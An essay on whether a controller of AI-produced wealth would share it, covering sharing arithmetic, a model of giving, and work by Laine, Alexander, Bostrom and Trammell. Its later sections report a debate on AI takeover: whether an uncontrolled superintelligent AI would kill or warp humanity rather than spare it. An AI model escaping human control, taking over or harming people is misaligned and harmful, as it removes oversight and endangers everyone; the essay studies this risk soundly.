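# Whether AI-produced abundance would make sharing cheap and likely

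## The argument that abundance makes sharing cheap

The abundance argument starts from the assumption that advanced AI multiplies the world's wealth many thousandfold and that one person, company or government ends up in control of most of it. Whoever controlled it could make everyone else rich by giving away a tiny share. Some writers conclude that even a mostly selfish holder would do so.

The supposition depends on labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, human labour earns about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year. If machines did the work, most of that money would go to their owners. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives the basic reasoning, which is that machines able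 to do everything people do, and more numerous than people, will earn more for their owners than people earn by working. It adds that this reasoning is too quick, because some goods are "human-intrinsic" and a machine cannot supply them. Even so, Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation will probably make inequality grow without end. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said the gains might concentrate in firms including itself, and The Decoder reports that it has proposed a national wealth fund.

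80,000 Hours argues that a small group that owned most of the wealth could also decide what happens to everyone else, because AI could replace the many willing people that large undertakings have always needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. A small group with an AI workforce would not have to persuade so many people to cooperate. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have one less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content, and citizens whose work nobody needed would gain nothing by striking. 80,000 Hours considers this outcome far from certain, since competition between AI developers or ordinary regulation might prevent it.

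In this section, the controller is the person, group, company or government that decides how to use AI-produced wealth. Sharing means giving people outside the controlling group goods, income or assets that they could not otherwise obtain. The question is whether a controller would share with people who have nothing it needs and no way to compel it. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine (2024) cites Adam Smith's remark that nobody's dinner depends on the benevolence of the butcher, and argues that once AI has replaced labour, dinner will depend on the benevolence of the state or of "AI plutocrats". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks.)

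### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Wealth becomes vast. Labour-replacing AI multiplies the resources at the controller's command many thousandfold.
2. The controller's personal wants are satiable. A limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely.
3. The controller has at least slight goodwill towards other people.
4. Nothing else makes sharing costly. It does not strengthen a rival, lower the controller's standing or offend its principles.
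5. So the controller shares.

Premise 2 needs the most explaining. A satiable preference, such as the desire for food or comfort, can be fully met. A linear preference never is, because each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. One commenter on Laine's essay argued that there is not much anybody could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another replied with a possible linear preference, the desire for a longer life. If more usable energy extends life, twice the resources might mean living twice as long, and having only half a planet would be a real loss. The distinction matters more as cosmic resources, the matter and energy of the solar system and beyond, come within reach, because someone who wants to fill the universe with something can use every galaxy, even though one is enough for anyone who wants comfort.

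A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let *B* be the gain to the recipients, and *w* the controller's goodwill weight, which is how much it values their welfare relative to its own uses of wealth. Let *R* be what the resources given away would have been worth to the controller, and *K* every other cost of giving. The controller shares when

*w* × *B* > *R* + *K*

Premises 1 and 2 push *R* towards zero, since a controller that already has nearly everything it wants loses almost nothing by giving a little away. Premise 4 sets *K* to zero. Premise 3 makes *w* positive, and given enough wealth, the left side exceeds the right even if *w* is very small.

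The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to deny a premise. If the controller's preferences are linear, *R* does not shrink as wealth grows, and only a controller whose goodwill exceeds a fixed threshold will give. If the controller is indifferent to what happens to the recipients, *w* is zero and no amount of wealth will lead the controller to share. Greater wealth alone is also no reason to expect *K* to fall, and *K* might well rise.

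### Small, cheap and likely

People who say sharing would be cheap may mean any of three things, and much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these meanings.

Dividing the cost of sharing by the controller's wealth shows that sharing would take only a small fraction of it. Sharing may be affordable even with less wealth than premise 1 assumes. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a growth model in which AI takes over tasks and, in the worst case, no new jobs appear. At present economic parameters, AI would have to be only about five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP. However, 11% is not a tiny fraction, and the result concerns only what the profits could pay for. One of the model's policy levers is the public share of AI profits, which somebody must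 be able to collect, and a controller that answers to no government could refuse to pay it.

Whether sharing is cheap depends on everything the controller thinks it would give up. Some things people want, such as rank or command, are positional, meaning that their value depends on having more of them than others do. Giving away a thousandth of a fortune may narrow the gap between giver and receiver by much more than a thousandth. Sharing can also threaten the controller's security. A king who gives a thousandth of his treasury to a pretender to his throne may lose the kingdom, even though he keeps nearly all of his money.

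The claim that sharing is likely is a prediction about how the controller will behave. Low cost helps, but the controller must also have a motive to share and keep acting on it. People often don't do things that would cost them almost nothing. The prediction also has to hold for everyone who might become the controller, including people nobody would have chosen.

### Who has made the argument, and how firmly

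*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) examines which features of policy would become more desirable, from many political standpoints, if AI came to far exceed human abilities. It doesn't forecast whether wealth would be shared, but it gives reasons for sharing it. Everyone alive would bear some of the risk of such a technology, whether or not they consented, so fairness calls for giving everyone a share of the proceeds. Most parties would also gain from agreeing in advance that the winners will pay the rest, as a form of insurance, because nobody yet knows who will come out ahead and most people value an extra dollar less the more they have. Satiable wants therefore support sharing in a second way, which doesn't rely on the winner's goodwill, provided that somebody can hold the winner to the agreement.

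Bostrom and colleagues call the remaining circumstance "cornucopia". If the economy grew until 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year and also provide futuristic healthcare, the cash alone would come to about $300 trillion for the 7.6 billion people of 2018. World output would then have to be about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that doublings might come every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

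At still higher levels of wealth, whether a state gives anything matters much more than how much it gives. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid changes little. If a state were so rich that 0.1% would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would be enormous, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might be minor. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the same point with a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and slightly about animals. Once the economy grows enough, this planner discourages factory farming. A planner who cared more about animals would do so sooner, and one who did not care about them at all would never do so.

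They call the quality they hope for "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematicians' symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. It amounts to premise 3 treated as a goal. They want policy to minimise the chance that the level of altruism turns out to be zero, which suggests they don't take a positive level for granted. They also restrict the principle to values that meet little objection apart from their use of resources, and that restriction is premise 4. They see two ways to secure such a future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over it, or at least one immensely powerful actor could happen to be magnanimous. When applied to a single controller, the abundance argument can rely only on the second.

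80,000 Hours argues that extreme concentration of power would probably be bad, but gives three reasons why such a future might still turn out all right "on some metrics". First, AI might produce so much wealth that most people live far better than the richest do today, though only "if the powerful chose to allow it". Second, leaders certain of keeping power for ever would have no rational motive to censor or torture, since autocrats repress people partly to protect their position. They might still do so out of spite or fanatical ideology. Third, the people who end up in charge might be unusually competent, or might have taken power reluctantly to stop a reckless race.

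80,000 Hours does not find these reasons "particularly compelling", although it thinks them plausible enough to weigh. It doesn't rebut them one by one, but the rest of its profile contains much of a rebuttal. It argues that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that even a well-meaning ruler, once secure, would be tempted to break promises whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no consequences for doing so. The second worry weakens the point about repression, because a ruler secure enough to have no reason to torture people also has one less reason to be generous. Generosity would then depend on the ruler's character, and the abundance argument needs a more optimistic view of that than 80,000 Hours holds.

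Laine concedes more of the argument, writing that with strong enough AI the danger is not "insufficient material comfort". The essay includes a calculation of how modest giving by a few rich Americans might end poverty worldwide. Laine adds that a slower boom, or a transition that strips much of the world of power, could put even comfort at risk. A commenter thought Laine had underplayed the point, because extreme abundance would probably meet everyone's material needs, and most of their selfish, non-positional wants too, as long as humans stayed in control of AI. Laine agreed, provided that some mix of culture, economics, politics and incentives continues to oppose "arbitrary despotism". This is a large proviso, because if a controller has nobody left to oppose it, the argument from abundance has to work without help from those forces.

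The blogger Scott Alexander has become more confident in this argument. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a reply to Laine, he wrote that "maybe" a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity would let the poor live like kings, and he pointed readers to a strong objection. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he told readers anxious about rule by a few AI oligarchs that "you'll be fine", because one AI company head had pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. He then clarified in *Open Thread 415* that he expects private charity and government welfare together to redistribute enough, which he puts at between 0.0001% and 1% of all wealth.

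Much of that welfare exists because voters can demand it. In the 2025 essay, Alexander thought it "pretty likely" that governments would tax the new fortunes, so his confidence depends partly on no controller having escaped democratic politics. If one has, he relies on that controller's goodwill. A reader who sided with Laine objected that altruism towards distant strangers depends on cultural forces that nobody predicts well and that AI is likely to disrupt.

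Economists working on the practical side of redistribution treat the question as open. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people who enter the transition with little savings might be unable to support themselves afterwards, and they categorize the main proposals for universal redistribution.

### What kind of evidence could settle it

Nobody has observed an economy thousands of times richer than today's, so premise 1 rests on growth theory and arithmetic. Premise 2 also relies heavily on theory, because it concerns what people would want after they had everything that money now buys. Today's billionaires offer a partial check. They have long been able to afford their personal comforts easily, and there are records of what they do with the rest of their money. Studies of how much people care about relative standing bear on premises 2 and 4, since a person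 who mainly wants to be ahead loses something with every gift.

Experiments can test premise 3 more directly. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. The dictator's position is like the controller's, but without rivals or politics. However, the stakes are small, and the experimenter picks the dictators. In a real contest for control, some kinds of people would be more likely than others to win, which is one reason writers such as Tom Davidson have studied how a small group might use AI to seize power.

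The evidence on premise 4 is mostly historical. Rentier states, which live on oil or other resource income rather than taxes on their people's work, come closest to not needing their populations. Famines in which the authorities could have afforded relief, and cases in which governments refused a cheap benefit on principle, show what *K* can consist of. None of those rulers was nearly as rich or safe as the controller in the argument, and a defender can fairly say that fear or scarcity drove some of their refusals. But a refusal that neither explains would be strong evidence against the argument, because more wealth would not obviously have changed it.

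## How rich a controller must be before sharing is cheap

The share of its wealth that a controller must give up equals the number of recipients times the amount each one gets, divided by the controller's total wealth. In symbols,

*s* = (*N* × *a*) / *T*

where *N* is the number of recipients, *a* the amount each gets and *T* the total. If *N* and *a* stay the same while *T* doubles, *s* halves. Nobody can call sharing cheap, then, without first saying how many people get how much, and out of whose fortune.

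### Laine's sixteen doublings

Laine considered an unpromising case in which AI enriches only the United States and the American government gives the rest of the world nothing, but American billionaires spend 1% of their wealth on transfers to foreigners. Laine calculated that their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

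The steps are easy to retrace. Eight billion people at $500,000 each comes to $4 quadrillion. For that to be 1% of the donors' wealth, they must own $400 quadrillion. Dividing by 70,000 gives about $5.7 trillion, which is roughly what American billionaires must own now for Laine's figures to work. Today the same 1% would come to $57 billion, or about $7 a person. (Smaller aims are much closer. Ending extreme poverty for a year would cost $258 billion, according to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, a page by a charity that asks people to promise part of their income, and that is under 5% of the $5.7 trillion.)

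At 3% annual growth, wealth doubles about every 23.5 years, so 16 doublings take about 375 years. If wealth doubles every year, they take 16 years. Laine had in mind an AI boom in which doublings take only months.

A gift one-sixteenth as large, $31,250 each, needs only four fewer doublings, because four doublings multiply wealth by 16. That shortens the wait by four years if wealth doubles yearly, but by about 94 years at 3% annual growth. Starting with 16 times as much wealth would also reduce the number of doublings by four. If a single controller held all the world's wealth, assumed to be about $500 trillion today, it could fund Laine's gift from 1% of its fortune after growing 800-fold, which takes between nine and ten doublings.

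| Who gives 1%, and how much each person gets | Doublings | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if wealth doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American billionaires, $500,000 | 16 | 375 | 42 | 16 |
| American billionaires, $31,250 | 12 | 281 | 32 | 12 |
| A controller of all the world's wealth, $500,000 | 9.6 | 226 | 25 | 9.6 |

Economists disagree about whether even the middle rate could last. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports an argument that sustained growth of 30% a year would make machines and skills obsolete faster than ever before, and that the people who owned those machines or had those skills would try to block that growth.

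Laine also measured wealth in "purchasing-power-for-human-needs", or how much of the things people need a fortune can buy. So a 70,000-fold rise in the market value of data centres would not be enough if housing and medical care stayed about as hard to produce as they are now.

The $500,000 is also a lump sum, so the income it provides depends on its return. At 5%, it would pay $25,000 a year. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect returns many times higher than that in a fully automated economy, so the same gift might support a much better life. But they also expect large investors to keep getting better returns than small ones, partly because the fastest-growing firms may stay private, so recipients might earn lower returns than donors.

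In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander makes a simpler calculation. If the economy grows 100-fold, 1% of the new total equals the entire old one, so redistributing 1% could keep people about as well off as they are today. After million-fold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. He compares these figures with the present United States, where about 2% of income goes through charity and 25% through government. He needs far less growth than Laine because he calculates only what would maintain current living standards, and because he counts everyone's wealth, not just that of American billionaires.

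### A moon for everyone

In January 2026 Alexander applied the same reasoning to cosmic resources. The company head whose pledge of a tenth reassured him in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the worst that readers could expect, Alexander wrote, was "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". (To terraform a moon is to make it habitable.)

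He was joking, but the arithmetic is sound. If Amodei ended up with a single galaxy of a hundred billion stars, a tenth of it would provide more than one star for each of the eight billion people alive, and a moon is a very small part of what orbits a star. If he had a million such galaxies, giving everyone a whole star system would take less than a ten-millionth of his holdings.

The pledge is weaker than the joke suggests. Giving What We Can asks signers for 10% of their income until they retire, and lets them add a percentage of their wealth, for which it suggests 2.5%. Its *Pledge to give* page words the promise as a tenth "of what I earn" and says that it is voluntary and not legally binding. An owner whose galaxies grew in value but paid him nothing might owe nothing under the pledge, and a retired owner certainly would owe nothing. Signers also give to whichever organisations they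 think can best improve other people's lives, and they might not think that a moon for everybody is the best use of the money.

Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. This answers the complaint about income but changes the arithmetic little, because a donor who gives 80% instead of 10% needs only three fewer doublings of wealth to give the same amount. At the scale of galaxies, a tenth is far more than enough, and a recipient should care much more about whether the donor keeps the promise than about the percentage.

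A donor could fully keep such a pledge while most people were still waiting for the money. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this minimum would have little effect if assets earned several times as much. A founder could put 80% of a fortune into a foundation that spent 5% a year and grew much faster than that. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts that commit to spending slowly to receive an ever larger share of the world's income.

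Receiving the moon also depends on conditions that no pledge can guarantee. AI has to remain under somebody's control and do what its owners intend. The people who made the pledges have to be among the winners. The donor's claim to the galaxy and the recipient's claim to the moon have to hold up if challenged. Alexander treats rule by a few rich owners as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for everyone, so he is not predicting that any of this will happen.

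Economists trust voluntary giving less than he does. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of the robots value one another's cooperation, and each cooperates only if the others give to the rest of the population every year. This arrangement could last, but it could also end if a shock disturbed it or the owners renegotiated, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. They do think pessimists may be too fatalistic about transfers in general, since nearly every rich country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour it does not value highly. But those transfers come through tax systems that can punish people who don't pay.

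### A floor is cheap and an equal share is not

Laine and Alexander both describe a floor, a fixed amount below which nobody falls. Growth makes a floor cheap because *a* stays fixed while *T* rises. An equal share is a fraction of the total, so *a* rises in proportion to *T* and *s* stays the same. A controlling group of a thousand people that divided its wealth equally with eight billion others would keep about one part in eight million, however rich it had become.

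Many proposals lie between the two. Trammell and Ho assume a basic income set at a fixed percentage of GDP, and remark that "universal high income" might be a better name if GDP were exploding. Recipients would grow richer every year, but the cost to whoever pays would always be the same percentage of GDP, as with the 11% in Nayebi's model. A controller who agreed to such a scheme would have to give up about a tenth of GDP permanently, so the argument that sharing costs next to nothing would not apply.

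A generous floor can coexist with extreme inequality. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Once nearly all income comes from capital, incomes become as unequal as capital ownership. Trammell and Patel suggest a coefficient of perhaps 0.95 at that point, even if everyone from then on saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses. They expect the rich to save more and earn more, which would keep widening the gap.

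Recipients would also find it hard to rise above the floor by their own efforts, so those who wanted more would mostly have to be given it. For the past 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of labour that better equipment and methods could make more productive. Full automation would remove that advantage, and natural resources would not soon replace it. They earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel note that even if the poorest countries owned all of them, those countries' share would probably not exceed 5% for a long while.

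Alexander grants that inequality might last forever and that a neighbour's "20% bigger moon" might grate on some people. He replies that people care about many kinds of status besides wealth. That may be a fair answer for well-off people whose neighbours have slightly more, but it is less relevant when the people who decide what happens to recipients are many thousands of times richer than they are.

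### Places and people that growth cannot multiply

Some things stay scarce however much machines produce. As Trammell and Patel put it, quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If the price rises as fast as the bidders' fortunes, buying the beach for someone takes the same share of a fortune as before. A controller also could not give it to everyone, however much they spent.

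Ordinary land is a harder case, and a more important one, because people need somewhere to live. Land is now cheap in places, and the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel think land might become much more valuable if owners started covering the world with solar panels and robot factories, and that the share of income going to natural resources, now 5%, would presumably approach 100% as technology neared its limits. A controller with cosmic resources would give up almost nothing, as a share of its total, by leaving people the Earth, since the planet catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But a controller that hadn't yet left the Earth would give up the sites for its own factories.

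Human attention is scarce in another way. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human being provides them. He and his colleagues asked people what they would really pay for an art print. People offered much more for a single print if an artist had made it than if AI had. When told there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers valued a connection with the artist, which the copies weakened.

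If he is right, a floor that promised everyone a human doctor or teacher would not get cheaper the way a supply of medicine would. The recipients are human too and could provide these services for one another, but this becomes difficult when richer people outbid them. In the same interview, Trammell doubted that such services would take up much of a rich economy's spending. He pointed out that people have kept inventing new things to buy besides songs, so singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

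### The transition years

This arithmetic assumes that the growth has already happened. A gift made beforehand costs much more. In Laine's example, a billionaire who gives someone $7 today gives up the roughly $500,000 it would have become after 16 doublings. A patient donor has a reason to wait, and will still have that reason after every doubling, because one more would again halve the share of the donor's wealth that the gift takes. Giving early may also slow growth. Trammell and Patel argue that when growth comes from accumulating capital, moving wealth from people who save most of it to people who spend more of it lowers the growth rate.

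Alexander's 100-fold growth would take about 18 years at 30% a year, which is a large part of a working life, and the recipients may need the money sooner. 80,000 Hours estimates that labour earns about half of world output. If AI replaced all labour before output had grown, making up the lost wages would therefore take about half of output. It would take a quarter after output doubled and a twentieth after it grew tenfold.

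Molly Kinder, who writes about AI and jobs, calls this period the "messy middle", a long stretch of disruption between today's mostly intact labour market and the abundance that Silicon Valley promises. She thinks almost nobody is planning for it. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Amodei has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Alexander accepts that people in the first industries affected, possibly very many of them, may have a very bad time before the economy has grown much, and that this hardship may outlast their savings.

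Patel asked his guests whether AI could destroy jobs without producing enough wealth to compensate the people who lost them. Trammell thought it possible but "a pretty narrow window", because technology able to replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow very fast. The exception is AI that costs only slightly less than the people it replaces. Suppose a firm replaces a programmer paid $100,000 with software that costs $95,000 in chips and electricity. The firm saves only $5,000, so redistributing the savings can't replace the lost salary. If the software costs $10,000, there is $90,000 to share.

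Even then, the money has to reach the right people. A government may not know who lost a job because of AI, and Patel wondered whether voters would accept paying $200,000 a year to a former Meta employee when many workers earn much less. Imas worried most about a slow "drip" of job losses. American telephone exchanges replaced their operators with machines between about 1920 and 1940, and the operators mostly found other work at lower pay. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points might be treated as a national emergency and bring quick help, as the Covid pandemic did, but a drip might never do so. Imas also warned that neither his models nor Trammell's include politics, so they are a poor guide to whether help would come.

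Imas saw little sign of mass job losses in the data at that time, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior software developers. The transition is therefore still mostly a forecast, and governments could prepare for it. Some forms of help work sooner than others. Imas said that giving citizens shares in companies would do little for someone who loses a job six months later, whereas a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would protect people from the day it became law.

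Sharing would cost owners the most in those early years, but people could still press for a settlement then, because firms would need workers and armies would need soldiers. Laine urges people to lock in the benevolence of the state before they lose that leverage.

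## Which values lead a rich controller to share

Growth makes it cheaper to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living, but whether a controller provides one depends on what else it wants. In a small model, the same growth can lead one controller to give away nearly everything and another to give almost nothing.

### A model of giving

Suppose a controller with wealth *W* gives away an amount *g* and keeps the rest. It values what it keeps, and it also values the gift, in proportion to its goodwill weight *b*. (The letter changes here because *W* now stands for wealth.) Its total satisfaction is

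value of keeping (*W* − *g*) + *b* × ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises by the same amount every time *g* doubles, so the controller cares as much about raising everyone's gift from $1,000 to $2,000 as about raising it from $10,000 to $20,000.

The controller does best when the last dollar it gives is worth as much to it as the last dollar it keeps. The last dollar given is worth *b*/*g*, and the value of the last dollar kept depends on how quickly spending satisfies the controller's own wants.

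If the controller's own use of wealth is logarithmic too, the last dollar kept is worth 1/(*W* − *g*). Setting that equal to *b*/*g* gives

*g* = *W* × *b*/(1 + *b*)

so the controller gives the same share of its wealth however rich it becomes. With *b* = 0.01 that share is just under 1%, which is almost exactly how Laine's imagined billionaires behave.

If the controller values its own use linearly, the last dollar it keeps is always worth 1. Then *b*/*g* = 1, so *g* = *b*, and the gift does not grow as the controller gets richer.

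The controller's own wants may instead fill up faster than a logarithm does. Let the value of keeping be −1/(*W* − *g*), a number that climbs towards zero as wealth grows but never reaches it, so that there is a ceiling on what wealth can do for its owner. The last dollar kept is now worth 1/(*W* − *g*)². Writing *k* for the amount kept, the condition becomes *bk*² + *k* = *W*, and its solution is

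*k* = (√(1 + 4*bW*) − 1) / 2*b*

For large fortunes, *k* is close to √(*W*/*b*). As the fortune grows, the controller keeps a larger amount, but the share it gives away approaches 100%.

The table below takes *b* = 0.01 and counts wealth in units of $1 trillion.

| Controller's wealth | Share given if own use is logarithmic | If own use is linear | If own use saturates faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | 1% | 1% |
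| $100 trillion | 1% | 0.01% | 38% |
| $10 quadrillion | 1% | 0.0001% | 90% |
| $1 quintillion | 1% | 0.000001% | 99% |

At $1 quintillion, the linear controller still gives $10 billion, or $1.25 for each of eight billion people. The logarithmic controller gives each person about $1.2 million, and the controller whose wants saturate gives each about $124 million. At $1 trillion, the three were indistinguishable. A rich person's record of giving is therefore weak evidence of what that person would do with a million times as much.

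If *b* is zero, the gift is zero in every row and every column.

Using ln *g* in the model favors the abundance argument because it makes the first dollar of giving infinitely valuable, so a controller with any goodwill gives something. With ln(1 + *g*) instead, the first dollar has only finite value. If *b* is still 0.01, the linear controller then gives nothing at any level of wealth, the logarithmic one gives only above $100 trillion, and the one whose wants saturate gives only above $10 trillion.

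In this model, each further dollar matters less to the controller than the one before, whether it spends the money on itself or gives it to other people. The share it gives rises towards 100% only if the value of spending on itself diminishes faster than the value of giving. So premise 2 of the abundance argument, that personal wants are satiable, is not quite enough.

### Sunlight for $77

Writers who fear that AI will escape human control altogether have argued most about the case where *b* is zero. Some optimists tell them that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would not need the Earth because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such an AI would probably kill everyone, thinks the size of the solar system is irrelevant. An advanced civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Leaving a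 gap for light to reach the Earth would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, which he wouldn't give to a stranger who asked.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point more generally in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A living human body needs about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, which is very little for an AI that can harvest stars. But the AI would spare that power only if it cared more about keeping humans alive than about anything else it could do with it. Similarly, most people could easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but hardly anyone buys it.

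They also doubt that the sacrifice is quite as small as the fraction suggests. The gap in the collectors would have to follow the Earth around its orbit, and heat from the collectors would overheat the planet unless somebody directed it elsewhere. An AI that had not yet left the Earth might want the oceans as coolant.

Yudkowsky adds that anyone who knew how to make an AI care about people would not need the solar system to be large. The 800 gigawatts are only about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. In the model, a modest *W* may be enough once *b* is positive.

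Critics replied that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, which is less than a tenth of a percent of his fortune and about a cent for every person alive. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would give something to the less fortunate would have been right. The reply to these critics is that donors choose their own causes. Arnault has given to the rebuilding of Notre-Dame and to French food charities, among others. If he spent his whole fortune on randomly chosen things that cost $77, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion of the countless possibilities.

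The comparison is uneven, though, because Arnault has to refuse nearly everyone who might ask. Giving $77 to every person on Earth would cost over $600 billion, more than three times what he had, while the gap in the collectors would serve all of humanity at once. A closer parallel would be Arnault paying $77 to save a whole harmless species from extinction, which he probably would do. But he would do it because he cared, so the example doesn't show that people are safe just because their share would be so small.

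### How far slight concern goes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the disagreement should be about whether an AI would care about people. In the discussion of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would decide whether it did. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

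Christiano bases his positive case on humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them, and he thinks humanity would collectively devote much more than a millionth of its resources to such creatures. Caring this little takes up almost none of one's resources, so there is little pressure to weed the trait out. He therefore sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care a million times less. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

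In the model, a controller with logarithmic utility gives away a share *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the weight it puts on goodwill. By his numbers, a weight of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is enough for it to give up the Earth's sunlight. A weight of one in a million would lead it to give about 2,200 times as much.

Christiano acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to harm. If helping people takes almost none of the controller's resources, then so does harming them, and a slight dislike would be as decisive as a slight kindness.

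Soares raised a different objection, that a slight concern may receive nothing if there is a more attractive use for the same resources. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures able to understand friendship, because that is nearer to what he really values. The logarithm in the model leaves out this possibility because it treats the gift to existing people as a separate budget item that nothing else can satisfy.

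A controller may also want to alter the recipients. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and that an AI fond of humans might likewise alter the humans. Slight concern could also go wrong, they write, if an AI granted every wish without safeguards and people soon destroyed themselves, or if it held humanity to the values of the 2020s forever.

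Christiano found this unconvincing, because someone who wants to help a creature and learns that it hates the proposed help normally tries something else. Respecting what people say they want may not lead to the best possible future for them, but it should rule out treatment they regard as no better than death. Soares came slightly closer to Christiano's view, allowing that an AI might keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

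### From machines to people

Most of this argument concerns AI systems that nobody controls, while the abundance argument assumes that people stay in charge. The point about indifference applies equally to both cases.

The worry about distortion applies much less to a human ruler. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that people overlook these dangers because they usually deal with other people, with whom they share an "enormous reef of values". A ruler who wanted strangers to be well off would already know what pain is, and that most people don't want their minds rewritten. Some rulers do want to remake their subjects, but usually to serve a principle or a creed, not because they misunderstand what a good life is.

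The outbidding argument carries over to human controllers better. A ruler who likes having happy people around might prefer to create new people who admire him, and might consider this generous. He might also care more about his descendants than about strangers, and labour-replacing AI could let him give his descendants whole worlds.

Christiano's evidence is also weaker when applied to a single person. He was estimating what humanity as a whole would spend, and that total can be well above a millionth even if many individuals contribute nothing. With a single controller, the outcome depends on that person's character, and kind people may not be the ones who win control. So the case for a positive *b* is stronger for humans in general than for AI systems, but weaker for any particular human than the average suggests.

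### Wants that never fill up

Even a kind controller may want things without limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines a stronger version of the abundance argument. In this version, people need less wealth to satisfy their selfish wants than their altruistic ones, so people millions or billions of times richer than anyone today would spend nearly everything on doing good.

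Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, but they see no guarantee that those wants will be altruistic. Somebody might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Others might want ever more shrines to themselves. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies the way others collect stamps. The desire to have more than a rival or to spread an ideology could absorb resources just as endlessly.

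A linear want may be barely noticeable in someone who is only moderately rich. A billionaire who would quite like a million copies of himself cannot buy them, so the wish never shows up in his spending. Once his other wants are satisfied, he may spend all the rest of his wealth on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that billionaires today give only modest fractions of their incomes to charity. They treat this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not change the proportion.

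Linear wants could also come to dominate through the market. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people whose wants are easy to satisfy would have little reason to keep distant resources or gamble on getting more. They might sell most of what they had to people with linear wants, who would accept more risk. Those buyers, whose wants are never satisfied, would then own most of the universe, even if they had started out as a small minority.

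Linear wants can also be altruistic, but they need not lead to sharing. A controller that wanted as much happiness as possible could fill galaxies with new minds designed to be happy. It would provide for the eight billion people already alive only if it gave them special weight, or if providing for them took too few resources to be worth avoiding.

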